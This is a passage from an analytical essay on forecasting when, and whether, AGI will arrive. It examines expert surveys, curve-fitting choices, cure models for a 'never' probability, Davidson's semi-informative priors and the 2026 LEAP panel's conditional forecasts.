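Even the few people who wrote "never" had little effect on the curves. Take someone who answers 20 years for 10%, 100 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. After the replacement, the third point is a 90% chance within 100 million years. A gamma curve can pass exactly through the first two points, and by year 100 million it stands at 100% instead of 90%. The squared error is only 0.01, and any curve that came closer to the third point would miss the other two by much more. The best fit is therefore determined by the first two points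 and reaches 90% after about 290 years. Grace and colleagues note that their results were insensitive to the number they substituted for "never". This example suggests why, since any large enough number would give the same fitted curve.

Respondents in the fixed-years half could express "never" only by answering 0% three times. The 15th-percentile answer for FAOL within 50 years is 0%, and answers could not fall over time, so at least 15% of those asked about FAOL answered this way. Someone who thinks FAOL is impossible would give the same answers as someone certain that it will come in 2100. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits these answers perfectly, so the date at which the fitted curve starts to rise depends on where the fitting software stops.

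### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

Because chance decided which questions people got, the two halves should hold the same views on average. In fact, they gave very different forecasts. The combined curve of the fixed-probabilities half reaches a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and that of the fixed-years half after 34. Grace and colleagues found fixed-years questions producing later forecasts in every round. Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019, when asking for years shortened forecasts by 57%. Adamczewski gives the fixed-years answers for 2023:

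| Chance within | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 0% | 6% |
| 20 years | 30% | 35% | 2% | 12% |
| 40 years | 50% | 55% | – | – |
| 50 years | – | – | 10% | 25% |

The probability that HLMI never arrives is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between the two halves' forecasts. Someone who puts the probability of HLMI ever arriving (π) at 40% can easily answer a fixed-years question with, say, 5%, 15% and 25%. But they can't give a date by which HLMI is 50% likely, because their π is below one half. They can write "never", skip the question, or give a date that assumes HLMI will arrive. Skipping would remove the most doubtful people from the fixed-probabilities half, and assuming arrival would make them look less doubtful than they are. Either would make this half's forecasts earlier.

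Skipped questions can't explain much of the gap between the two groups. Half of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-years group, only about a third gave it a 50% chance or more by then, judging from the median answer of 30% and the 85th percentile of 75%. Skipping by doubters could raise that share from a third to a half only if a third of the group skipped the question. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question.

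Much of the difference between the halves could arise because some respondents give dates that assume arrival. Suppose that the typical respondent has a π of 60%, and so a 40% probability of never, and that fixed-years answers are unconditional while fixed-probabilities answers are conditional on arrival. Dividing the fixed-years medians by 0.6 then gives conditional probabilities of 17%, 50% and 83% at 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities medians are 10%, 50% and 90% at 5, 20 and 50 years. The two sets agree exactly at 20 years, and the later points lie on almost the same smooth curve.

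But the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers also appears where a never-probability can't explain it. Adamczewski examines the automation of retail sales work. The median fixed-years answer is a 90% chance within 50 years, and more than a quarter of respondents said 100%, so the typical respondent's never-probability is at most 10%. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents thought it would take 20 years or less to reach 50%. Assuming that automation eventually happens would raise the 50% only to about 56% (50% divided by 0.9), which is far too little to explain the difference. Something else about being asked for a year makes people answer earlier, and it presumably affects their answers about HLMI too. Some of the HLMI gap may still come from doubters who assumed HLMI would arrive, but we can't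 infer a π of 60% from it.

The gap between the headline medians for HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents put it later, but suggest that two differences in the questions may have mattered. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of several particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption".

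That assumption affects what "never" covers. A respondent who worries about a devastating war should leave it out of the HLMI forecast but can include it in the FAOL forecast. But the assumption can't explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years should be at least the mean chance of HLMI, 35%, multiplied by the chance of no disruption. The actual figure is 12%, so respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption within 20 years at about 65%. More likely, they pictured something harder when they thought about whole occupations.

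### How much the choice of curve matters

Adamczewski questioned nearly every step between the raw answers and the headline dates, starting with how well the gamma curves fit. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. Most of the fits were acceptable, but in the worst cases the curve went exactly through two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%, a 777-fold difference in odds.

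He traces the worst fits to the use of squared errors, which treat a gap of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same gap near 50%, although the former represents a much bigger change in belief. He prefers the log loss,

−Σ [p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the probability that the respondent gave and q is the one on the fitted curve. If p is 90%, this penalty grows without limit as q approaches 100%, so a curve can no longer ignore the respondent's last 10% at so little cost. He also tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, as well as "flexible" curves of his own that pass exactly through all three points.

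Adamczewski ran many variations and found that the choice of curve had no dramatic effect on the combined forecast, probably because most individual fits were already good enough. This suggests that the 2047 date is robust to the choice of curve, at least for the answers as people gave them. But the comparison can't be used to estimate π, because every curve in it is a complete probability distribution that ends at 100%. Testing whether the data favour a lower ceiling would require fitting curves whose ceiling can vary.

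The method of combining people's forecasts matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities in each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues take the median shape and the median scale, and draw a single gamma curve from them. Other methods fail, largely because some answers are close to "never". The mean of the predicted years is useless when a few answers are in the millions. The geometric mean of odds, which many forecasters recommend, breaks down if one person's probability is exactly 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from those values in nearly every year.

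Means and medians treat sceptics very differently. On the divided panel of ten experts, the mean probability levels off at 60%, but the median eventually reaches 100%, as if the four sceptics did not exist. On the doubtful panel, both level off at 60%. Adamczewski's results show the effect on the real survey:

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
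| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the FAOL analysis gives a median of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The mean FAOL curve takes more than 800 years to reach 80%, because a minority of respondents gave very late dates, very low probabilities, or the word "never". His combined forecast gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight, yet it reaches 80% before either mean curve. Taking the median removes most of the long tail, which is where any belief in "never" ended up.

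Adamczewski also plotted the distribution of individual FAOL forecasts for particular years. For 2080 and 2100 they form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, and he calls opinion "extremely polarised". The HLMI forecasts never split so sharply. The split over FAOL could reflect disagreement about whether it will ever happen, but a probability near zero for 2100 could equally come from someone who expects FAOL in 2200. By 2500 a majority of the curves are near 100%, though a substantial minority are still far lower.

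Some of the split also comes from how the questions were worded. Among people asked the fixed-years questions, the 85th-percentile answer for 2073 was only 60%, so few of them can belong to the upper cluster a few years later. Most of that cluster must have been asked the fixed-probabilities questions. Half of all the people asked those questions gave a 90% date within 100 years, and many gave a much earlier one. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided, because it depends so heavily on the wording.

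### Three curves through the same answers

Letting the ceiling vary does not settle the matter either. The median fixed-years answers for HLMI were 10%, 30% and 50% at 10, 20 and 40 years. Imagine one respondent who gave exactly those answers. The best-fitting gamma curve passes near them, at 13%, 27% and 51%, and reaches 90% after about 110 years. A cure model, F(t) = π · F_u(t), has a ceiling as well as a shape and a scale, so it can pass through all three points exactly. But it needs a formula for the conditional timing F_u, and there are several reasonable candidates:

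- Weibull: F_u(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/b)^k). This extends the constant hazard to hazards that rise or fall steadily.
- Lognormal: F_u(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Boag used it for his cancer patients.
- Fréchet: F_u(t) = exp(−(t/s)^(−α)). It has a much longer tail of late arrivals.

The survey's three dates, 10, 20 and 40 years out, are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, which makes the algebra easy. For the lognormal, Φ⁻¹(F/π) is a straight line in ln t, so its value at 20 years must be exactly halfway between its values at 10 and 40. If π = 0.6, the three ratios F/π are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which are symmetrical around one half, so the condition holds. The conditional median is then 20 years, and σ is 0.72.

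For the Fréchet, −ln(F/π) must shrink by the same factor each time the date doubles. Writing L for ln π, this requires

(L + 1.204)² = (L + 2.303)(L + 0.693)

where the three numbers are −ln 0.3, −ln 0.1 and −ln 0.5. The squares of L cancel and leave −0.588 L = 0.146, so L = −0.249 and π = e^(−0.249) = 0.78.

For the Weibull, −ln(1 − F/π) must grow by a constant factor. The equation has no neat solution, but trying different values gives π = 0.515, or about 0.52. The three quantities are then 0.216, 0.873 and 3.53, each about four times the one before. All three models agree with everything the respondent said, but not with each other afterwards:

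| Chance of HLMI within | Weibull | Lognormal | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 years | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 years | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| 100 years | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| 200 years | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| Ever (π) | 52% | 60% | 78% |

The probability of "never" is 48% in the Weibull model, 40% in the lognormal and 22% in the Fréchet. The conditional median also varies, from 18 years for the Weibull to 27 for the Fréchet. π could be even higher than the Fréchet model's 78%. If we moved the lognormal model's 40% for "never" to arrivals more than a century away, the curve would still pass through all three points, and π would be 1. The answers alone require only that π be at least 50%, the last answer. In cancer-trial terms, the follow-up is too short, because the ratio r at year 40 is 0.06 for the Weibull, 0.33 for the lognormal and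 0.72 for the Fréchet, all above the recommended limit of 0.05.

The imaginary respondent also stands in for a crowd, and medians taken question by question need not describe anyone in it. Suppose three people answer as follows:

| | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% |

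Nobody gave the answers in the last row. A is certain that HLMI will arrive, while C seems to think it will come either within ten years or not for a long time, if ever. Any π calculated from the medians does not represent the view of any respondent.

Means are safer to fit because the average of the individual curves must pass through the average answers and level off at the average π, the probability that HLMI ever arrives. The mean fixed-years answers for HLMI were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%. A Weibull cure model passes through these points with π = 0.68, and a lognormal one with π very close to 1. Fitting the means therefore leaves an even wider range for the probability that HLMI never arrives, from 32% to almost zero.

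For FAOL, the choice determines whether there is a median. The mean answers were 6%, 12% and 25% at 10, 20 and 50 years. A constant hazard of 0.58% a year with π = 1 gives 6%, 11% and 25%, and reaches 50% after 120 years, not very far from the published date of 2116. A constant hazard of 1.6% a year with π = 0.44 gives 7%, 12% and 25%, which fits slightly better but never reaches 50%. The published date is 43 years after the last year covered by the fixed-years questions, so for the half of the sample asked those questions, it depends on the assumption that the curve keeps rising towards 100%.

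Adding a later year to the questionnaire would be of limited help, because the three HLMI models are only about seven percentage points apart at 100 years, and rounding answers to the nearest ten could easily hide that difference. It would be better to ask each respondent directly how likely it is that HLMI will ever exist. If the imaginary respondent answered 60%, the conditional probabilities would be 17%, 50% and 83%, with no need to assume a formula. An answer of 100% would mean that the remaining half of the probability was for HLMI arriving after the last year in the questionnaire.

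The fixed-probabilities half would need a second change. After giving a π, respondents could assume that HLMI arrives at some point and say in how many years it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Someone with a π of 40% could then answer all three parts. The survey already has respondents make this assumption when it asks about the consequences of HLMI, so it would only need to add a question about how likely HLMI is to arrive at all.

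## A prior that gives weight to AGI being impossible

A forecaster can choose a starting value for π, the probability that AGI ever arrives, and revise it as the years pass, instead of inferring it from survey answers. Davidson did this in 2021 in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than hiring the human.

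He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Once a year this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived, but learns nothing else about what AI systems can do. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year. The answer is now partly out of date, because its evidence stops at the end of 2020, but few forecasts since have been as explicit about the possibility that AGI never arrives.

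### Laplace's rule and a lower starting point

The starting point is a rule Laplace devised for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed at first that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

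For AI, each year is a trial, and all 64 trials up to the end of 2020 were failures. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a chance of 1 − 65/81, or 20%, by the end of 2036. But the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. If each month were a trial, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the two imaginary days with two numbers that can be adjusted. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first year of research succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to p when the failures come in. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

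1 / (1/p + n/v)

With p = 1/300 and v = 1, that chance falls from 1/300 in the first year to 1/364 after 64 failures. When v is 1, p also has a simple meaning, since a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies even odds of success within 299 years. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful visual guide to the model, gives p as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a p of 1/300.)

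### What 64 empty years do to "impossible"

In every version so far, AGI is certain to arrive if the trials continue forever. To change that, Davidson gives "AGI is impossible" an initial weight w, equal to 1 − π as judged in 1956. The updated weight depends on how surprising the failures would be if AGI were possible.

With one virtual success, the chance that a trial fails after k earlier failures is (1/p − 1 + k)/(1/p + k). When n of these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

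chance of n failures = (1/p − 1) / (1/p − 1 + n)

If AGI is impossible, the failures are certain. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on "impossible" after n failures is

w / (w + (1 − w) × chance of n failures)

This is the formula that Maller and colleagues use for the chance that a long-term survivor is cured, applied to a research field. For p = 1/300, the chance of 64 failures is 299/363, or 82%, and an initial weight of 20% becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%. Other values of p give:

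| First-trial probability (p) | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, if w = 0 | AGI by 2036, if w = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 23% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The last column rises and then falls. A higher p makes AGI more likely in each coming year if it is possible at all, but it also makes the 64 failures less likely if AGI is possible, so more weight moves to "impossible". Above a certain value of p, the second effect is larger than the first. With w at 20%, the chance of AGI by 2036 peaks at 8.2%, when p is 1/33.

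A forecaster who starts with Laplace's p of one half ends up with a weight of 94% on "impossible" and a chance of about 1% by 2036. One who starts with a p of 1/1000 also ends up at about 1%, but with a weight of only 21% on "impossible". They would report the same low probability even though the first has almost concluded that AGI can't be built and the second always expected it to take centuries.

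For his final estimate, Davidson set w at 10% and mixed three kinds of trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system. Researcher-years and computing power were both growing fast, so the versions based on them count more trials in the years to 2036 and make the failures before 2021 more surprising. An initial 20% weight on "impossible" rises to 28% in his central researcher-year version and 50% in one of the aggressive compute versions.

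The mixture gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The results he published for each kind of trial imply that the initial 10% on "impossible" grows to about 13% by 2020. So of the 80% probability that AGI does not arrive by 2100, about 13 points are for "never" and 67 for a later arrival. Epoch AI lists the date by which the same forecast reaches 90% as later than 2100, but the forecast never reaches 90% because π is about 87%.

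These figures don't cleanly separate "never" from "very late". Davidson raised the weight on "impossible" partly to allow for the view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work would have a negligible chance of success, which is a view about timing. Some of his timing curves also include outcomes close to "never". If the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, each 1% increase in their total work after that takes longer than the one before. In this scenario, his central researcher-year version gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years of effort, although the curve formally reaches 100%.

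### Dividing the failures between whether and when

Each year without AGI lowers the chance of success in the next year for two reasons: AGI looks less likely to be possible, and it looks harder to build if it is. With p = 1/100 and w = 20%, the chance of AGI in the following year is 0.80% in 1956 and 0.43% after 64 years without success. Most of this decline comes from the yearly chance if AGI is possible, which falls from 1/100 to 1/164, while the probability that AGI is possible falls from 80% to 71%.

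That division depends on v, which no observation of AI research has fixed. With the same p and w:

| Virtual successes (v) | Yearly chance after 64 failures, if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/740 | 23% |
| 1 | 1/164 | 29% |
| Unlimited | 1/100 | 32% |

With unlimited virtual successes, the yearly chance never changes. This is Nora's model, so empty years can only make her more confident in the wall. A forecaster with v at 0.1 thinks that AGI is probably either very easy or very hard. The failures mostly rule out "very easy" and do relatively little to support "impossible". Davidson finds the update with v at 0.1 much too large and the update with v at 10 much too small, but he bases this on intuition.

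In one of Davidson's compute models, failures even raise the estimated chance that AGI is near. He assumes that developing AGI takes at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what a human brain does in two weeks, and probably no more than 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. He sets aside 20% for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ is not enough and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 factors of ten in between, so each starts with a 4% chance of being the one that suffices.

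Suppose the first ten all fail. They had 40% of the probability between them, so the next one's chance rises from 4% to 4/60, or 6.7%, and the share set aside rises from 20% to 33%. A model like this suits someone who is confident about an upper limit, because each failure leaves fewer places where the answer could be. Davidson's main model has no upper limit, and the same failures are a reason to expect a longer wait.

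### Objections to the inputs

One academic reviewer would have preferred an analysis of the decisions that depend on the forecast, but most objections concern its numerical inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. Davidson chose his range for it by comparing AGI with other projects, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, in a median of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures the list omits. He also compares AGI with notable mathematical conjectures, and estimates that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

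He has a better answer to the complaint that a "trial" could be any length. If p is chosen to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years, then switching from yearly to monthly trials lowers p but increases the number of trials, and the two changes cancel.

Davidson also uses the table for "impossible" to choose p. Values above 1/20 produce updates towards "impossible" that he considers implausibly large, and he takes this as a strong reason to reject those values. This is a legitimate way to make one's beliefs consistent, but it won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that the early researchers had good reason to expect quick success and that their failure is strong evidence against AGI.

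A defender of a high p could reply that the failures before 2000 hardly count, because computing power comparable to a brain's was not affordable until about then. Starting the count in 2000 leaves only 20 failures. For p = 1/10, this lowers the weight on "impossible" in 2020 from 67% to 45% and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.9% to 20%. For p = 1/300, the weight falls only from 23% to 21%. Davidson replies that the start date matters little within his preferred range, and he gives late starts some weight in his final estimate.

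One could also argue for a much earlier start, since people have been trying to automate their work for thousands of years. Davidson answers that technology progressed far less in a year of antiquity than in a modern year. If we weight years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 is worth only 139 to 220 modern years.

The model is plainly wrong about the 1950s, because it makes AGI more likely in the first year than in any later one. Davidson tried a version in which several independent problems must all be solved, keeping the chance of success within 100 years at 25%. With two problems, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with 100 it rises to 6.9%. The effect on the probability that AGI is impossible is even smaller. With two problems, each with a p of 1/100, an initial 20% still becomes 23% by 2020.

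The model's most serious limitation is that it leaves out everything AI systems can do. Davidson did this deliberately, to produce a starting point that could be updated with other evidence. He does show one simple adjustment, in which someone who could see in 2020 that AGI was at least five years away counts those years as failures in advance. This would lower Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But the adjustment uses the state of AI only as a reason to expect delay, and progress can also be evidence that AGI is possible.

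### What progress up to 2026 adds

In Davidson's model, the weight on "impossible" can only rise, though slowly, until AGI arrives, when it drops to zero. With p = 1/100 and an initial weight of 20%, counting the six years from 2021 to 2026 as failures raises the weight from 29.2% to 29.9%. The progress made in those years would cancel that increase if it were only about 4% more likely in a world where AGI is possible than in one where it isn't.

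The progress has been much stronger evidence than that. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, reviewed some of it in its second-quarter update for 2026. In surveys, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25-fold in September 2025 and fourfold seven months later. The group points out that the staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but this bias would have to have grown considerably to explain the increase. Anthropic's Opus 5 model has also matched human experts at judging which research ideas are promising, on tasks where the answer can be checked.

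How much this evidence should reduce the weight depends on why someone thinks AGI is impossible. It weakens the view that machines can't do original intellectual work. But people who think some last part of human work will always be out of reach would have expected roughly this kind of rapid progress in coding anyway. Many of the sceptics in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues may hold this second view.

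Suppose, for illustration, that a 30% weight on "impossible" is divided equally between the two reasons. Suppose also that, compared with the case where AGI is possible, the progress is 5% as likely if machines can't do original work and 80% as likely if the last few tasks are out of reach. The weight on "impossible" then falls to about 15%, almost all of it from doubt about the last few tasks. Further progress on coding would barely reduce that doubt. Progress on the tasks that Davidson listed in 2021 as far beyond AI, such as running a company or being a good parent, would be more informative.

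Davidson's definition of AGI also includes a limit on cost. He points out that humans are proof that general intelligence can exist. This is a good argument against AGI being impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that a machine could do everything a person can at the same cost.

### Models in which arrival is built in

More recent models use the evidence that Davidson excluded, but tend to give less weight to the possibility that AGI never arrives. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research many times with different parameters. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The December 2025 version estimated when this would arrive by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. The forecasters expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, so they think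 this length should reach infinity at some point.

The 2026 version adds a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In this method, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. AI Futures Project set the curve's ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people always remained better at some important tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. This assumption may well be right for coding, but it rules out any simulated run in which some coding tasks are beyond AI. A run can still take a very long time if the growth of computing power and research slows down.

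Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote in December 2025 that a model of this kind is appropriate only after one has considered whether AGI is "even possible at all". He said he had done so and thought AGI within a decade was a very serious possibility. In effect, he settles π by argument and uses the model only for the conditional timing.

Simulations also require a decision about whether to count runs that don't reach the milestone, as Müller and Bostrom's survey did for "never" clicks. Suppose that 150 runs out of 1,000 have not reached the milestone when the simulation stops. If the total includes them, the median is the date of the 500th arrival and there is no 90% date. If it excludes them, the median is roughly the date of the 425th arrival and the 90% date is that of the 765th.

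The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgement before publishing their own views, and these published figures put limits on "never":

| Forecast | Published figure | Largest possible never-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 compute model, AGI | 50% by 2050 | 50% |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025, automated coder | 90% by 2085 | 10% |
| Another AI Futures forecaster, 2026, automated coder | 80% by January 2035 | 20% |

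These figures are upper limits, and the true values could all be zero. Lifland's forecast is the most detailed, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Going from 50% to 90% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 50%. A lognormal curve that assigns about 9% to "never" would pass through all three dates, but so would a curve with a longer tail that assigns nothing to "never". Lifland moved the 90% date from the model's 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Those are reasons to expect delay, so the longer tail is probably closer to what he meant.

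Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when that much would be affordable. According to AI Futures Project, her median was 2050. Models of this type can represent "never" as the probability that training requires more computing power than people will ever be able to afford. The 20% that Davidson set aside for requirements above 10⁴¹ operations includes this possibility, but it also includes systems that need more than that and are eventually built.

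The conditions attached to a forecast can also change between editions. Since its second-quarter update for 2026, AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Before then, some of its forecasters already assumed this, although the documentation implied the opposite. The 80% by 2035 therefore doesn't account for possible bans, while Lifland's 90% by 2085 may or may not.

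Disappointing evidence also has a different effect in these models than in Davidson's. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after encouraging evidence. A reader asked how another year of data would affect the uncertainty. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, the forecasters might become less confident if arrival came to look further off, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail. Davidson's model would move part of that probability to "impossible".

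## The 2026 expert panel that asked the two questions separately

Surveys seldom ask experts both how likely AGI is to arrive and when it will arrive if it does, but a spring 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) came close. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed the panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

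The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Respondents first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated when.

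*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that the event would happen. Given that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

### Putting the answers back together

Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the overall chance:

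| Date | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between their conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters' overall chance is 40% by 2047. If their conditional dates are as spread out as the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054.

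The table also implies that an expert with these beliefs should grow more doubtful that the panel will agree before 2100 the longer it goes without agreeing. The probability that it does not agree before 2100 starts at 20%. It rises to 20/60, or 33%, if there is no agreement by 2050, and to 50% if there is still none by 2065.

According to the heading above these results in the institute's post, a majority of experts think AGI will come this century, and their median forecast is 2050. The text below the heading states the condition clearly, but anyone who reads only the heading will probably conclude that experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50%, rather than the 40% they gave.

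The misreading also distorts comparisons with other surveys. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is meant as an unconditional median, so the comparable LEAP date is 2057. Using the headline date instead would make the gap between the surveys three years rather than ten. The larger gap is also more surprising, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and so ought to be easier to meet.

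A headline date can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that by a later wave many doubters have decided that AGI will come, but mostly late in the century. The probability of agreement before 2100 rises to 95%, and the conditional chance by 2050 falls from 50% to 45%. The overall chance by 2050 rises from 40% to 43%, but the conditional median moves past 2050, so journalists would report that experts now expect AGI later.

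### Medians that don't quite multiply

The 40% is an approximation, because the median of a set of products is not generally the product of the medians. Imagine two panels of three experts. Both panels give the same answers to each question, but different people give them:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | By 2050 if so (first panel) | Overall | By 2050 if so (second panel) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
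| A | 60% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 48% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, although the typical member's overall chance is 30% on the first panel and 48% on the second. Multiplying medians gives the correct result if ranking the experts by how sure they are that AGI will arrive produces the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. Real experts probably tend toward this pattern, so 40% is unlikely to be far off. The institute could remove the problem by multiplying each respondent's answers before taking the median.

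The recombined figures also describe a typical expert, not the whole panel. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. If the variation in AGI dates splits similarly, a curve pooling all the experts' views would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's curve.

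### "Before 2100" is not "ever"

The remaining 20% covers both AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that never arrives. Even with a deadline that late, the recombined figures can't separate the two, because two quite different curves fit them almost perfectly. One is a lognormal in which AGI is certain to arrive eventually, with a median of 31 years from 2026 and a σ of 1.03. The other is a Weibull cure model in which the probability that AGI ever arrives (π) is 84%, with a scale of 33 years and a shape of 1.39.

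| Date | Recombined answers | Lognormal, π = 100% | Weibull, π = 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2200 | – | 95% | 84% |
| Ever | – | 100% | 84% |

So the experts' answers are compatible with a 0% or 16% probability of "never", and with 20% if nothing can happen after 2100. By the standard used for clinical trials, the follow-up is still too short, because the ratio r at 2100 is 0.24 in the Weibull model, about five times the recommended limit.

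The 2100 deadline also makes the conditional dates earlier on average, because it excludes every later arrival. The median date is 2050 if AGI arrives by 2100. If we assume only that AGI arrives eventually, the median is 2051 in the Weibull model and 2057 in the lognormal.

### Forecasting a vote

The forecast event is a majority opinion. The institute chose this because no agreed test can settle whether AGI exists, whereas a proof can settle another of the panel's questions, whether AI has helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses the wider difficulty that forecasting tournaments work badly when feedback is slow and good proxies for the outcome are hard to find. A vote at least produces an answer that everyone can check, but the institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so any vote in 2060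 is hypothetical.

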